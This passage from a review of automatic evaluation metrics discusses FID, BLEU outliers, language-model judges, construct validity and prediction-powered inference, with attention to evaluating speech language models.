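Training on Inception features cut FID by three quarters but barely changed the CLIP distance. Training on SigLIP features more than doubled FID but halved the CLIP distance, though SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captions, which gives it some advantage on that measure. Yang and colleagues thought the version with the lowest FID did not produce the best-looking samples.

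A better feature network doesn't remove every problem, because the choice of real images matters too. The diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns noise into an image in a series of steps. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) increased the number of steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally gave better images according to ImageReward, an automatic predictor of human preferences. FID improved when the real images were faces, but got worse when they came from COCO, Flickr30K or ImageNet, which show varied scenes. With DINOv2 features, whether the score improved or worsened still depended on the dataset.

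Lee and Pak attribute 70.7% of the variation between datasets to how tightly the real images cluster, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from only six datasets. The two face collections are much denser than the other four, and among those four, density doesn't predict the trend well. As with wav2vec, most of the apparent effect comes from the gap between two groups.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for COCO. It splits the distance into contributions from each direction in feature space. One direction out of 2,048 accounts for two thirds of the rise in FID. It runs roughly from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single object. COCO photographs tend to be cluttered, and the generated images drift further towards simple compositions as the number of steps increases, from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations away from the photographs.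 The formula squares that gap, so the distance in this direction rises by about 40%.

FID correctly measures here that the generated images have moved away from COCO. The mistake is to treat distance from COCO as a measure of image quality. The evidence that quality improved is also weaker than it looks, since ImageReward is another automatic score. Similarly, a speech model that speaks more clearly than an average audiobook reader could get a worse score if a researcher measured its resemblance to audiobooks.

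### BLEU and the worst translation systems

Machine translation has the longest record of comparing automatic scores with human ratings. BLEU, introduced in 2002, counts how many words and short phrases in a translation also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the 2019 round of an annual competition in which people rate translation systems and researchers check which automatic scores agree with those ratings.

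They looked for systems whose human ratings were far from the rest. For each system with rating s, they computed

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

and removed it if z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. Medians are useful here because a terrible system hardly moves them, whereas it would drag down a mean and inflate a standard deviation. These are some of the correlations between automatic scores and human ratings:

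| Translation | Systems, before and after | Score | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22, 20 | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | 22, 20 | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | 11, 9 | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | 11, 10 | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original sentence instead of a reference, correlates strongly with human ratings for English to German, but the correlation disappears when two bad systems are removed. Outliers can also hide a good correlation, as they did for BLEU with Gujarati. The implementation matters too, because another version of BLEU fell from a correlation of 0.92 to 0.42 when the outliers were removed from the same English–German systems.

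The recalculated GSLM correlations show this pattern. A scatter plot would make it visible immediately, but Mathur and colleagues' rule would not have detected it. Applied to the nine GSLM systems' ratings, the rule flags none of the three wav2vec systems, with or without a prompt. Three bad systems out of nine are enough to widen the median distance, so the most extreme z is only about −2.2.

Correlations computed on small groups of systems are unstable even without outliers. For German to English translation, BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four.

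Most researchers want to know whether their new system beats the old one, not how 22 systems rank, so Mathur and colleagues compared all 1,362 pairs of systems. Papers at the time typically reported gains of one or two BLEU points. When BLEU scores differed significantly by up to 3 points, people saw no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. For differences of 3 to 5 points, people saw none in about a quarter. When BLEU scores did not differ significantly, people still preferred one of the systems about half the time.

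Newer scores were wrong less often, but more than half of each score's errors were cases that all five scores got wrong, so a majority vote would not have corrected those.

People still publish BLEU scores that disagree with human ratings. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), Claude ranked first for Hausa on the automatic scores, but human raters preferred GPT-4o. With only three systems, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well half the time. The case therefore shows that automatic scores and human raters can favor different systems, but not how often they do.

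### Language models as judges of text

For open-ended text, researchers now often use a language model to judge which of two answers is better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) compares the choices of GPT-5.2, no longer OpenAI's newest model, with about 55,000 human preferences between chatbot answers. The model's choices matched the human preferences 68.34% of the time.

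That sounds poor, and for any single comparison it is. Over many comparisons, it may be good enough. Suppose that people prefer chatbot A to chatbot B 60% of the time, and that the judge's mistakes are equally likely in either direction. The judge would then choose A in

0.60 × 0.6834 + 0.40 × 0.3166 = 53.7%

of comparisons. That is still a majority, but it takes about 710 judgments to distinguish 53.7% from an even split, compared with fewer than 100 human judgments for 60%. The judge is so cheap that this is often a bargain.

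All of this assumes that the judge's mistakes don't favour either system. If the judge scores longer answers higher and B's answers are longer, the judged share for A could fall below half. More comparisons would then only increase confidence in the wrong result, because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

The question of construct validity that Hopton and colleagues raised about sWUGGY and sBLIMP also applies to benchmarks for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) divides construct validity into parts that researchers can check separately. A benchmark has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important aspects of an ability. It has *convergent validity* if its results correlate with those of other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if they correlate less with tests of something else.

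*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, a model's scores on them should agree to some extent despite the quirks of each test. But agreement alone doesn't show that the benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, because they might all be measuring the size of the model.

M-MOS may fail the discriminant check. It is supposed to measure meaning, but among the six working GSLM systems it tracked the clarity of the sound more closely than it tracked the vocabulary and grammar scores.

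### What is different about speech

The problems described so far can occur in any medium. Likelihood can diverge from sample quality, a few bad systems can inflate a correlation, and a score is limited by the features it uses. Inception's features miss parts of a face because the network learned to represent something else, and features from an early layer of HuBERT don't distinguish words from fluent nonsense for much the same reason.

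Prosody has no real counterpart in written text. A text model's tokens convert back into exactly the letters a reader sees, so no step like speech decoding can spoil a good sentence. Readers can also reread a difficult line. Chen and colleagues suggest that their token-only model chose better words but delivered them poorly, a failure that can't occur in written text.

Many image models do have a decoder, but FID, unlike sWUGGY and sBLIMP, covers it, because researchers compute the distance on finished images.

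The closest parallel is in video generation. The usual score, the Fréchet video distance, uses features from a network trained to recognise actions. According to Lee and Kim, earlier researchers tested it by distorting real videos in two ways, either identically in every frame or differently from frame to frame, which makes the picture flicker. The flicker barely worsened the score. Using features from a different network, VideoMAE-v2, made the score more sensitive to it.

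Pitch that jumps around is the same type of fault, since each moment may sound acceptable even though the sequence sounds wrong. The remedy suggests that a speech score needs features that track changes over time. It doesn't show how those changes affect listeners, because the flicker experiment has no equivalent of a missed word.

Human evaluation also differs between images and speech. Image researchers can ask people whether a photograph is real and count their errors, because the question has a right answer. Speech researchers have to rely on listeners' opinions when they ask how meaningful a generated continuation of an audiobook is.

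### Checking a score before relying on it

A high correlation across systems is the usual evidence for an automatic score, and it is the easiest to get. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, examined systems that write answers to questions. Their automatic score, ROUGE-L, measures overlap with a reference answer. It correlated well with human judgments across systems, but across one system's individual answers the correlation was only 0.31. The answers divide up as follows:

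| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 19.6% | 56.0% |
| Incorrect answer | 1.3% | 23.1% |

A high ROUGE-L score is good evidence of a correct answer here, since 94% of high-scoring answers were correct. But a low score is almost no evidence of a wrong one, because about three quarters of the correct answers scored below 0.5. These answers usually used different words from the reference. A developer could fix many wrong answers without raising ROUGE-L much, or raise it by copying the reference's phrasing without fixing any.

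Easy prompts can inflate item-level correlations, as easy tasks can on SALMon. Researchers can avoid this by comparing two systems on the same prompt. They subtract one system's human rating from the other's, do the same with the automatic scores, and correlate the differences. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses such differences to check translation scores.

The check that matters most to a researcher choosing between two good models is agreement on close pairs. It takes four steps:

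1. Rate every system with enough people to tell which pairs really differ.
2. Sort the pairs by the size of the gap in the automatic score.
3. In each size group, count how often people prefer the system with the better score, how often they prefer the other one and how often they can't separate them.
4. Find the smallest gap at which the score is right often enough for the decision at hand.

Nobody has published such a table for sWUGGY, so readers can't look up what a gap of 1.27 points means. Making one wouldn't take much new work, because Kando and colleagues already have both kinds of score for 21 versions of one design.

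An automatic score needs to be checked against human ratings again when a new kind of system appears. BLEU's correlation with human ratings changed from year to year while its formula stayed nearly the same. Mathur and colleagues think the correlation was low between 2006 and 2012 partly because the systems tested included good rule-based ones, which worded their translations differently and got low BLEU scores. FID similarly underrated diffusion models. In speech, an old score could be inaccurate for a new model that uses learned features or a separate channel for the voice.

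### Correcting many automatic scores with a few ratings

A biased score can still be useful if people rate some of the same items. The method, called *prediction-powered inference*, uses the rated items to measure how far off the automatic score is:

estimate = mean automatic score on all items + mean of (human − automatic) on the rated items

Suppose an AI judge grades 4,000 continuations from one speech model and gives them an average of 3.60. People rate a random 200 of these and give them an average of 3.30. The judge's average for the same 200 is 3.68, which is 0.38 higher, so the estimated human average for all 4,000 is 3.60 − 0.38 = 3.22.

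This is lower than the 3.30 from people alone. The judge graded the 200 slightly higher than the whole set, which suggests that they happened to be slightly better than the rest, and the estimate corrects for that. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for yes-or-no labels, the estimate is unbiased whatever the sample sizes. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however large that bias is.

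Unbiased doesn't mean precise, though. A bad judge adds noise, so it helps to give the automatic score a weight w:

estimate = human mean + w × (automatic mean on all items − automatic mean on the rated items)

With w = 1 this is the formula above, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. If there are so many automatic scores that their overall mean is practically exact, and people rate n items, the variance of the estimate is

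(σ_H² − 2 × w × r × σ_H × σ_A + w² × σ_A²) / n

where σ_H and σ_A are the standard deviations of the human and automatic scores and r is their correlation across items. The variance is smallest when w = r × σ_H / σ_A. Putting that back into the formula leaves

σ_H² × (1 − r²) / n

Human ratings alone have a variance of σ_H² / n, so the best weighting multiplies it by 1 − r². The number of ratings needed for a given precision shrinks by the same factor. This table shows how many ratings would match 1,000 without a judge, assuming equal standard deviations for the column with w = 1:

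| Item-level correlation r | Ratings needed with w = 1 | Ratings needed with the best w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,400 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 600 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 190 |

An automatic judge with a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings reduces the number of human ratings needed by only 25%. With the unweighted formula, it gives no reduction, and at a correlation of 0.3 that formula is worse than having no judge. The 25% reduction shrinks slightly when the number of automatic scores is limited. If people rate 200 of 2,000 items, the reduction is 0.9 × r², where r is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 22.5%.

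*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this to comparing two systems by using the difference between them on each item. It proposes ranking automatic scores by r² averaged over all pairs of systems, which is roughly the share of human ratings each score would save. On translation data, comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs. Because the correlation is squared, even a score that disagrees with people can save ratings if it disagrees consistently.

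For speech, the likely savings in human ratings vary widely. In the WavAlign study, Gemini 3 Flash's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings of meaning, which would save about half the ratings. Its correlation for the delivery of VITA-Audio's replies was 0.29, which would save 8%. Kando and colleagues found a correlation of 0.105 between ASR perplexity and meaningfulness, which would save about 1%. These figures are rough because none of the correlations is for differences between two systems. But they suggest that a judge will save the fewest ratings on prosody, where speech researchers most need help.

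Disagreement among raters also limits how many human ratings an automatic score can save. Chaganty and colleagues separate the variation between items from the disagreement among people who rate the same item. For the overall quality of summaries, the two were equally large. Even a perfect automatic score would have a correlation of only 0.71 with single ratings, and could save at most half of them. In practice, automatic scores saved 7% to 13%. Asking people to edit a summary until it was good, instead of rating it, cut the disagreement among them to about a quarter, though each judgment cost more.

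Translation and summarisation researchers can use these methods with almost any of their scores. In speech, the methods need an automatic score for the same clips that people rate, which ASR perplexity, MOS predictors and AI judges can provide. sWUGGY and sBLIMP are unsuitable because they score prepared recordings instead.

The rated clips must also be a random sample, with a separate sample for each system. A correction measured on a token-only model may be wrong for a model with learned features, since a judge that reads transcripts could overrate only the first. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) reports that a small number of human labels consistently improved judges' raw grades across its datasets, but those judges were grading text.

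The corrected score estimates the average human rating, so any fault in how people rate also affects the score. If listeners mark down the content of speech because they dislike the voice, the corrected score will have the same bias, with a narrower margin of error.
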